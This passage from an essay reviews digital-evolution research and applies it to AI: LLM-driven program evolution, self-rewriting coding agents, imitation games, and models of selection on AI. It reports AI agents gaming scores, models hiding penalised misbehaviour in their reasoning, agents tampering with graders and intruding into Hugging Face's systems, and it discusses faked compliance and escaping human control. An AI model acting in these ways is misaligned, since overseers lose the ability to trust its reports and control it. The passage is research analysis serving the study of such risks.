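Hintze did not test the approach he considers most promising. A model could copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy (train it further) on a collection of text that is also inherited and varied. The copy would keep its parent's abilities, and the changes would come from learning instead of random damage. Hintze calls this Lamarckian self-modification, after the theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. He knows of no experiment in which such a collection of text is inherited, mutated and selected.

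Freezing could still occur in this mode. Fine-tuning uses resources and may do harm. A lineage that skipped it would avoid both, so selection would preserve fine-tuning only if the improvements outweighed them.

Some evidence suggests that a model can usefully change its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let models edit their weights and test the results, without any further training. The best edit by a model with 27 billion weights raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Smaller models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, made edits that left them unable to solve any of the problems. The largest model withdrew its edits in five of its first eight sessions that included a final check. Every session started from the original weights, so improvements did not accumulate.

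Models can also pass on what they have learned without changing their weights. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports an Anthropic test in which a model's success rate rose from 45 to 84 percent over five generations, with later instances using notes left by earlier ones. Neither result shows what would happen if the altered models or the notes had to compete to reproduce.

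## Experiments in which language models supply the variants

In Hintze's experiments, language models were the organisms, and their mutations were copying errors or random changes to weights. A language model can also be the mutation operator, which produces heritable variants. The experimenter's software gives the model a program, asks for a changed version that might do better, and tests the result.

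Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a well-known system of this kind, keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite some of the better ones, and scores the offspring with an evaluator that the user normally supplies. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several.

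AlphaEvolve is a genetic algorithm in which a language model generates variants that are better informed than random mutations. Software outside the evolving programs copies them, as in most of the experiments in this section. Mutations therefore can't change how the programs reproduce, so parasites like Tierra's and non-mutators like Hintze's could not arise.

### Informed mutations and the model's habits

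Random mutations don't depend on what the code does, so many are harmful. A language model can rewrite many lines at once and usually leaves a working program.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). They took 36 cases in which a mutation had produced a new best program, and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. In the typical case, all ten new programs ran and the evaluator accepted them. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but reached a median of 76 percent of its score. Prompts that had already led to a success may be easier than ordinary ones, so these results probably overstate how often a model's mutations work.

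The model also makes some kinds of mutation more common than others. The most common edits in these runs adjusted numerical settings, although edits that improved efficiency or changed a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took intermediate programs from the mathematical tasks and let an ordinary optimiser adjust their settings, with only 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the adjusted program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the later progress on these tasks was therefore tuning that did not need a language model.

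Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. They suggest that the cheaper model's ideas were generally worse but added variety.

### Core War against all earlier winners

The *Digital Red Queen* experiments used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write programs for Core War. The name refers to the hypothesis that organisms must keep adapting just to keep up with rivals that are also adapting.

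Core War programs, called warriors, start at random places in a memory of 8,000 cells and try to make each other crash. In a battle among *N* warriors, the software spreads *N* points evenly over the available time, and the surviving warriors split each moment's points equally. If one of two warriors destroys the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

Each run begins with one warrior. In every round, the model evolves a new warrior against all previous winners at once, and the best one joins the list of opponents. The old winners never change. Within a round, the software sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind. Keeping only the single best warrior gave worse results, especially in later rounds.

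The researchers first tried single rounds, evolving one warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents.

| Programs tested | Result against human-written warriors |
|---|---|
| One program written without evolution | beats 1.7% on average |
| Best of eight such attempts | beat 22.1% |
| All the evolved specialists together | beat 89.1%, beat or tie 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist | beats or ties 27.9% on average |

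Each specialist came from a search of 1,000 steps, so the comparison with eight attempts does not separate the effect of selection from the effect of making more attempts. The last row shows that the specialists were narrowly adapted to their own opponents.

The researchers then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors. They measured how many of 317 human-written warriors each winner could beat or tie, and this number rose on average over the rounds. One of the warriors they chose as examples beat 80 percent of the human-written warriors and tied with another 4 percent.

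The 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, which the researchers measured by listing each winner's scores against the human-written warriors. The convergence was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs. Some of it may result from the improvement, because warriors that beat most opponents have similar lists of scores however they win. The same model wrote all the mutations, so the runs were not fully independent.

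The code did not converge. The researchers measured this with a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the source text. If the model had just tended to write the same program in every run, the code should have become more similar too. But an embedding may also reflect names and comments, so it could miss similarities in the instructions.

Having warriors compete against up to ten earlier winners, rather than only the latest, also produced 77 percent fewer circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The earlier winners play a similar role to the diverse parasites in Avida, which could still infect hosts that returned to an old defence.

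### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution to coding agents. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change.

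The system begins with one simple agent and an archive that stores its descendants. At each step, outside software picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. The parent studies records of its performance, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code. The software then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. The underlying language model never changes, and agents cannot alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

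After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20 percent for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The Polyglot scores are for a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
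| No self-modification: the first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive clearly mattered, since the version without it hardly improved. The evidence for self-modification is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so chance may explain part of the roughly ten-point differences. Picking the best of many agents on a small sample also inflates that agent's score. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 percent of tasks and the first agent solved 14.2 percent.

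Some improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 percent of that benchmark's tasks, compared with 19 percent for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only about one percentage point on that benchmark when Zhang and colleagues switched models, which is poor support for their claim that its improvements generalise across models.

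This experiment comes closer to self-replication than the others in this section, because a parent's coding ability affects whether its offspring work. About 51 percent of the agents produced on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent in the versions without an archive or without self-modification. Even informed mutations can therefore be fatal about half the time when they alter the program that makes the next mutation.

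Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. The archive let the system build on these weaker agents, much as harmful mutations occasionally served as stepping stones in Avida.

Later systems changed parts of the design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be edited. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

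### Users who imitate successful peers

Selection can also act on which AI models people choose and how they instruct them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either collective or selfish. Each model had already written 512 strategies for each attitude in each game, first in words and then as code. Each strategy was a rule for whether to cooperate, based on what had happened earlier in the game.

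The users played three games of 20 rounds in groups of 4 or 64:

- In the public goods game, the software doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource that can run out if they take too much.

After each generation, every user compared payoffs with a random peer and might copy the peer's model and attitude. The probability of copying was 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the peer's payoff minus the user's own and payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1. A user had a 55 percent chance of copying a peer who was ahead by 0.2 and a 45 percent chance of copying one who was behind by 0.2. Users also occasionally switched model or attitude at random.

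The table shows the average results at the end of 100 runs, each of 2,000 generations. A welfare score of 0 percent is the lowest total payoff possible in the game, and 100 percent is the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
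| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, selection favoured selfish instructions in all three games, and welfare collapsed. The selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini ended with 65 percent of users in the public goods game and 80 percent in the collective risk game.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. If half the users are collective, a random group of 4 has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely collective, and such groups can earn enough for others to imitate them. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 2 × 10^19.

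The payoffs also changed with group size. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but about 0.03 in a group of 64. A player therefore gains nearly twice as much by not contributing in the bigger group, so the result does not isolate the effect of having more agents.

Selection in this experiment could act only on six combinations of model and attitude, with strategies fixed in advance. The strategies played anonymously, so they could not communicate or build reputations. The experiment is good evidence that copying successful peers can spread selfish instructions under these conditions, but it is not evidence of what real users will do.

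### Animals that compete by name

In *Evolutionary Ecology of Words* (Suzuki and Arita, 2025), the organisms are names of animal species that move around a grid. When two names meet, a language model picks the stronger animal, and the winner's name replaces the loser's. The same model supplies the mutations. When prompted for one similar animal, it tended to give the same answer each time, so the researchers prompted it for ten and picked one at random.

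They ran ten trials of 300 steps, each with 80 individuals. More than 100 species appeared in each trial, but one species or a group of related species usually came to dominate. The most common species at the end differed between trials and included the blue whale, the Amur tiger and the extinct shark megalodon.

A single longer run, with 200 individuals and 2,000 steps, kept more variety. A poisonous frog made up 20 to 40 percent of the population for much of the run, and a malaria parasite later reached 60 percent. But individuals occupied only 2.5 percent of the grid's squares, instead of 31 percent. Fewer encounters could have slowed the spread of winning names, so the variety may not have come from the larger population.

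Suzuki and Arita counted 3,704 names in the long trial. This probably overstates the number of species, since "orca" and "killer whale" competed as separate names in one of the short trials. The results also depend heavily on one model's associations, because the same model generated the variants and determined the winners.

### Comparison with earlier digital evolution

The Core War warriors converged somewhat in performance, which is closely tied to fitness, but not in code. This fits the pattern that Bundy and colleagues noted in earlier experiments. Repeating the runs with several unrelated models would show whether the shared mutation operator contributed to the convergence.

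In the Avida populations of Chow and colleagues, competition for resources kept several types alive, but in the Core War experiment and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the software keeps an archive of weaker variants that would otherwise disappear. Both experiments show that diversity helps the search, but they do not show that competition among the programs would maintain it. The small populations of animal names had no such archive, and one type usually took over.

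The Core War experiment is also only partly an arms race, because old warriors never evolve in response to new ones, as Avida's parasites did in response to their hosts. The fiftieth winner adds one opponent to a list of about fifty, so each new winner changes the conditions less than the last. This partly explains why the warriors' behaviour changed more slowly in later rounds.

Programs can still exploit the score when a language model supplies informed mutations. In a Darwin Gödel Machine run with a different goal, one agent got a perfect score by satisfying the check without doing the work the check was meant to measure. The Core War researchers had to modify their simulator because model-written programs exploited unusual cases, such as numbers that grew extremely large.

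Scores can also be misleading without any obvious trick. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs from programming contests on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its hidden-test result fell by 1,610 rating points. None of these experiments tested whether language models produce more exploits than random mutation on the same task.

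## Theory and comparison on which results carry over to AI populations

*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* points out that experiments with digital organisms are real instances of evolution, not simulations of it. Their results still depend on the conditions in each system, such as whether programs can run their neighbours' code. A result carries over to AI models or agents only if they meet the conditions that produced it. Whether they do can differ between training, the choice of models by developers and users, and replication without human help.

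### Training, choice and replication

Gradient training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each calculated to reduce its errors or raise its reward. This is optimisation, but it does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because the network has no offspring and competes with no other network. A developer who trains several networks and keeps the best one adds selection to the process.

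Developers and users select among AI models. Models differ, people copy some of them far more than others, and new models resemble old ones when a developer reuses their weights, data or methods. This selection is mostly explicit, because people compare test scores, prices and answers.

In autonomous replication, an AI system would copy itself to other computers and keep running without anyone's approval. This scenario is the closest to Tierra, but digital copying is normally exact, so Hintze's argument about exact copies applies unless something else, such as fine-tuning, introduces variation.

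| | Tierra and Avida | Gradient training | Choice by developers and users | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who copies | The organism | Nobody | People and their software | The AI system |
| What is inherited | Instructions | Nothing, since one network persists | Weights, data, methods, prompts | Weights, prompts, notes |
| Source of variation | Copying errors | Calculated adjustments | Redesign, further training, borrowed ideas | Fine-tuning or self-editing |
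| What selects | Survival and reproduction, plus rewards in Avida | Nothing, though a score guides the changes | Tests, prices and preferences | Access to computers and avoiding shutdown |
| Population | Often thousands of organisms with many genotypes | One network | Many copies of few models | Limited by available hardware |
| Use of others' resources | Code in Tierra, processor time in Avida if enabled | None | Outputs, tools and shared computers | The same, plus any hardware the copies can take |

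The number of copies can be a misleading measure of population size. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem. If all of them used the same model and instructions, they were 10,000 individuals with one genotype, with no heritable variation for selection to act on.

There are few enough separately developed models that chance can affect which ones succeed. In the standard formula for asexual populations, a variant with a 5 percent advantage that starts as one of ten individuals has a 15 percent chance of taking over, compared with 10 percent for a variant with no advantage. If it starts as one of 10,000, its chance is 9.5 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for a variant with no advantage. Companies do not choose models at random, so this is only an illustration, but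 it is a reason not to assume that every successful model is better adapted.

### Exploited measures under training

Agents can exploit the measure used to judge them even without natural selection. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Training and selection can both favour whatever raises the score. But the example doesn't show that training taught the agents particular tricks, because a capable model may work out an exploit while doing a task, whereas an Avida organism needs a mutation to acquire one.

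A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Lo and Zhao cite, is a closer parallel to Ofria's test environment. Developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the models continued the misbehaviour but hid it. Ofria's organisms had also evolved to pass a check without losing the trait it was meant to remove.

### The conditions behind the main findings

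| Finding | Condition that produced it | Do AI models or agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitism | Programs could reproduce by using other programs' code or processor time | Partly: agents can use one another's outputs and tools, but people usually control copying |
| Exploited measures | The score or rule differed from what the experimenter wanted, and variants could reach the gap | Yes, under both training and selection |
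| Selection for robustness | Inherited errors ruined many offspring | Not with exact copying, but possibly where people repeatedly alter models |
| Falling mutation rates | Most mutations were harmful, and lineages could inherit a lower rate | Not while developers make the changes, but possibly in self-modifying systems |
| Cooperation among relatives | Help went mainly to carriers of the same inherited trait | Yes, where copies of one model work together in a population with other models |
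| Contingency | Separate populations met different chance events | Probably, though nobody can replay AI development |
| Stagnation | Tasks, niches or forms of interaction were limited | Not while people keep adding tasks and data, but possibly in a closed system |

Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of the agents in the OpenAI evaluation took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used another organisation's computers, but this would be parasitism in the biological sense only if it helped a lineage reproduce. A more direct analogue of Tierra's parasites would be a piece of text that causes agents to copy it into their messages or notes. The text would use the agents' processor time to reproduce, and versions better at getting copied could spread without any change to the models' weights. The conditions for this seem easier to meet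 than those for a model that copies itself.

The results on mutational robustness carry over poorly to models that people copy exactly. In the growth formula, a robust strain beats a faster one only above a certain number of mutations per copy. Exact copying produces no mutations, so the faster strain wins. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that it is unclear where most mutations in AI would come from. Designers might introduce them deliberately, and they might be large.

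Robustness could matter again if models often go through further training, compression or distillation (training one model on another's output), because a model that keeps its abilities after such changes could leave more usable descendants. This is a guess from the Avida results, and testing it would require data on which models people build from and how often the derived models fail.

When copies of one model mostly meet each other in a population that also contains other models, their relatedness is close to 1. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help copies can then spread whenever the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. This does not show that such a tendency has already evolved. Waibel's robots reached their final levels of sharing after 500 generations of selection, and present models have no comparable history of selection for helping copies. The rule also gives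 no reason to expect models to help people. For example, an agent that protected another copy from an evaluator would count as altruistic under the rule.

If the pattern that Bundy and colleagues noted in experiments on contingency also holds for AI models, the models should become similar in whatever buyers and developers measure and reward, and differ more in traits that hardly affect which models people choose. Shared training data and borrowed methods would also make models similar, so similarity alone would not show that selection was the cause.

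### Does competition make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will probably favour AI systems that preserve themselves and seek power. According to Boudry and Friederich, he begins from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and people or systems retain and copy some of their features. He then reasons that natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Altruism towards relatives, or towards partners that return favours, evolves only in special circumstances, which he thinks are unlikely to hold between humans and much more capable AI.

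Digital evolution experiments support part of this argument. Nobody rewarded parasitism in Tierra, yet parasites spread because they reproduced faster. In the imitation study by Willis and colleagues, selfish instructions spread widely in large groups.

But Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits spread. In *Tapes Together Strong*, stealing stayed rare even though a program gained more energy in a single encounter by stealing than by showing restraint. Barricelli's first numbers met the conditions and evolved almost nothing of interest. Predicting whether selfishness will evolve requires knowing how it affects reproduction in a particular environment, which the conditions do not specify.

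Boudry and Friederich make a similar objection, using a framework by Peter Godfrey-Smith that treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. A population is a clearer case if inheritance is accurate but imperfect, variation comes in small steps, and success depends on an individual's own features. They argue that AI development is a marginal case for several reasons:

- Engineers understand something about the systems they change, so variation is not blind.
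- New designs can replace old ones in large jumps.
- Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent merge instead of branching like a tree.

Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems to domestication, because people can select AI systems for obedience as breeders have selected animals for docility. Competition between companies need not favour aggressive systems, since customers may want docile ones. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "go feral", meaning that the systems reproduce and compete without human supervision.

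The experiments support the distinction between reproduction that people control and reproduction that they don't. Parasites like Tierra's, for example, can arise only among programs that copy themselves. Too much exchange between lineages can also undermine evolution, as it did in Core World.

Their reassurance is weaker when the population can exploit the measure used for selection. A breeder selects what the test detects, which may not be what the breeder wants. GenProg was a form of domestication, yet it produced a program that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list. The problem remains when changes are large and informed, as a Darwin Gödel Machine agent also exploited its score. These exploits were not selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but they show that people can control all reproduction in a population and still get behaviour they did not want.

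Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use similar categories in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. They think evolvable AI may soon emerge from existing trends. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that they and Boudry agree that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on human-level intelligence. Viruses can be dangerous without any intelligence, and Tierra's parasites also spread without it.

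The disagreement is mainly about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that many of their examples, including methods that evolve prompts and whole models, belong to the breeder category because humans set the benchmarks and control reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

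This explains why they want to act before anyone knows how close the danger is. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they call for complete central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Ofria's test gives a practical reason to worry about partial control. When a blocked variant has a large advantage, even a small gap in the test can let its descendants take over.

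The two categories can also overlap, as in Avida, where self-copying organisms earn rewards that people define. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system is evolvable enough to require controls. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities. This seems sensible, because whether a system can evolve depends on both the model and who controls copying and variation.

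Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, consider selection pressures among many interacting agents, including pressures from training and from the choices of people who deploy and use agents. This fits the imitation study, in which selfish instructions spread although no model copied itself. However, "selection pressures" here covers both optimisation and selection. Experiments in which a measure was exploited are relevant to both, while those on parasites and kinship apply only where something reproduces.

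### How quickly could AI systems adapt?

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare natural selection with inherited learning and with deliberate search. This draft and their draft on coexistence are both dated November 2026. They disclose that ChatGPT and Claude helped with derivations and checks.

In the model, each individual takes action *a* with an inherited probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. In each generation only one action succeeds, the same one for everybody, and it is *a* with probability *p*. Individuals that choose it leave *m* offspring and the rest leave none. A large lineage therefore multiplies by *mf* when *a* succeeds and by *m*(1 − *f*) when *b* does. Its long-run growth is highest when *f* = *p*. A lineage that always chose the more likely action would die out the first time the other one succeeded.

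Lo and Zhao then change *p* permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest have the old one. The table gives the average number of generations until the growth lost to outdated behaviour falls to 1 percent of its starting value.

| Mechanism | What happens to the outdated lineage | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Its behaviour stays the same, and the adapted lineage slowly replaces it | 145 |
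| Lamarckian | Learning closes 10 percent of the remaining gap each generation | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, it adopts a variant that closes a random share of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, five variants | It adopts the best of five such variants before learning | 4.1 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow here mainly because the adapted lineage starts so small. It outgrows the other lineage by only about 8 percent per generation, so each tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations. Lamarckian adaptation, which works through learning, can start without any adapted individuals, but it is not always faster. It takes 223 generations when learning closes only 1 percent of the gap per generation.

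The advantage of agent-directed search follows partly from assuming that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always picks the best one. When Lo and Zhao instead give the evaluator a wrong target, the agent approaches it just as fast as it would have approached the right one, and testing more variants only gets it there sooner.

In this model, the whole population can still recover because reproduction depends on actual success, not on the evaluator, but the recovery may be very slow. If the best value of *f* is 0.6 but the evaluator's target is 0.5, the correct lineage grows only about 2 percent faster per generation than the misdirected one. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need roughly 460 generations to make up half the population.

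For AI models, this correction may not happen, because if developers use the same faulty evaluation to decide which models to copy, reproduction also depends on the evaluator. Ofria solved his problem by tracking real replication instead of relying on a separate test. That gave him the independent information that the correct lineage provides in Lo and Zhao's model.

The model leaves out mutation, interactions between agents, and the possibility of getting stuck. Its agents always get closer to their targets, whereas populations on rugged landscapes often have to pass through worse variants to reach better ones. The model also assumes that the agent keeps searching, although selection lowered mutation rates too far in Avida and stopped mutation altogether in some of Hintze's populations. Lo and Zhao's results therefore describe how fast a lineage can improve if it keeps searching, but not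 whether selection would keep it searching.

### When does dependence on humans favour helpful AI?

In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao ask whether AI systems that rely on people would evolve to benefit them. They define an individual as the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model, and a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which they take to last from three months to a year. Each individual in a lineage either performs a service for humans, with an inherited probability, or uses all its resources to multiply.

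In a normal generation, helping costs a fraction *c* of an individual's offspring. With probability *p*, a failure such as a fault in shared weights or hardware hits the whole lineage. Humans then restore helpful individuals with probability *s* and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage may also be able to restore itself. If its own capacity is *a* times that of humans, and humans give no other rewards, selection favours a helpful share of

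*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The following examples apply the formula to a failure in one generation out of 20 and a cost of 10 percent.

| Accuracy of human restoration (*s*) | AI's own capacity relative to humans' (*a*) | Helpful share favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 98% | 0 | 48% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 2.5% |
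| 100% | 0.53 or more | 0% |

Helping insures a lineage against failures. If help is perfectly targeted and lineages cannot restore themselves, a lineage that never helped would die out at the first failure. A lineage that always helped would lose offspring in every normal generation, so a mixture of helping and not helping grows fastest in the long run.

If humans restored everyone equally, selection would favour no helping at all, even if AI depended on humans completely. Helpful lineages would bear the burden of helping, while their competitors would share the benefit. Vostinar and colleagues found a comparable effect in Avida when programmed death helped every organism nearby.

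Selection may also remove the conditions that favour helping. If an AI population grows while human support stays fixed, each system can receive less support, which makes AI's own capacity relatively more important. People who make no effort to distinguish helpful from unhelpful systems can benefit from the efforts of those who do. The share of helpful actions that selection favours may also be too small to sustain humans. If helpful and harmful actions have equally large effects and AI's influence has no upper limit, at least half of AI's actions must be helpful for humans to be sustained.

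When AI cannot recover without people, the human population in the model never declines to zero, because a shrinking human population also weakens AI. Avida's hosts had similar protection, since their parasites could not survive without them. When AI can grow on its own, the outcome may depend on chance. Humans secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 simulations that had the same starting point but different failures.

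Lo and Zhao also consider direct control, in which people reduce the reproduction of systems that appear unhelpful. In their example, real compliance reduces offspring by 10 percent, only appearing compliant by 15 percent, and escaping control by 20 percent. The evaluation misclassifies 10 percent of systems. Selection then favours real compliance only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of offspring. A weaker penalty favours open disobedience, while a stronger one favours the appearance of compliance because some really compliant systems are penalised by mistake. By the same formulas, if the evaluation is wrong 30 percent of the time, no penalty makes real compliance the most successful strategy.

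The result depends on faking taking more resources than complying. In Ofria's experiment, faking probably took few resources, since organisms only had to respond to a few fixed numbers. If faking takes fewer resources than complying, it outcompetes compliance at every penalty in the model. Making tests hard to recognise may therefore be more useful than making penalties harsher.

Another weakness of the insurance argument is that it assumes individuals in a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others do not. Copies of one AI model may well act alike in the same situation. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that if all individuals in a lineage took the same action at once, mixing the two behaviors would offer no protection, and the lineage would generally do best by always helping or never helping.

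Selection can also be very slow in their model. In three simulations of the period after human control ends, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach its long-run behaviour. At 50 AI generations per human generation, this is at least 300 years. Developers would retrain or replace models many times in that period, so these slow changes matter more for AI systems that reproduce on their own than for models whose developers decide what to copy and change.
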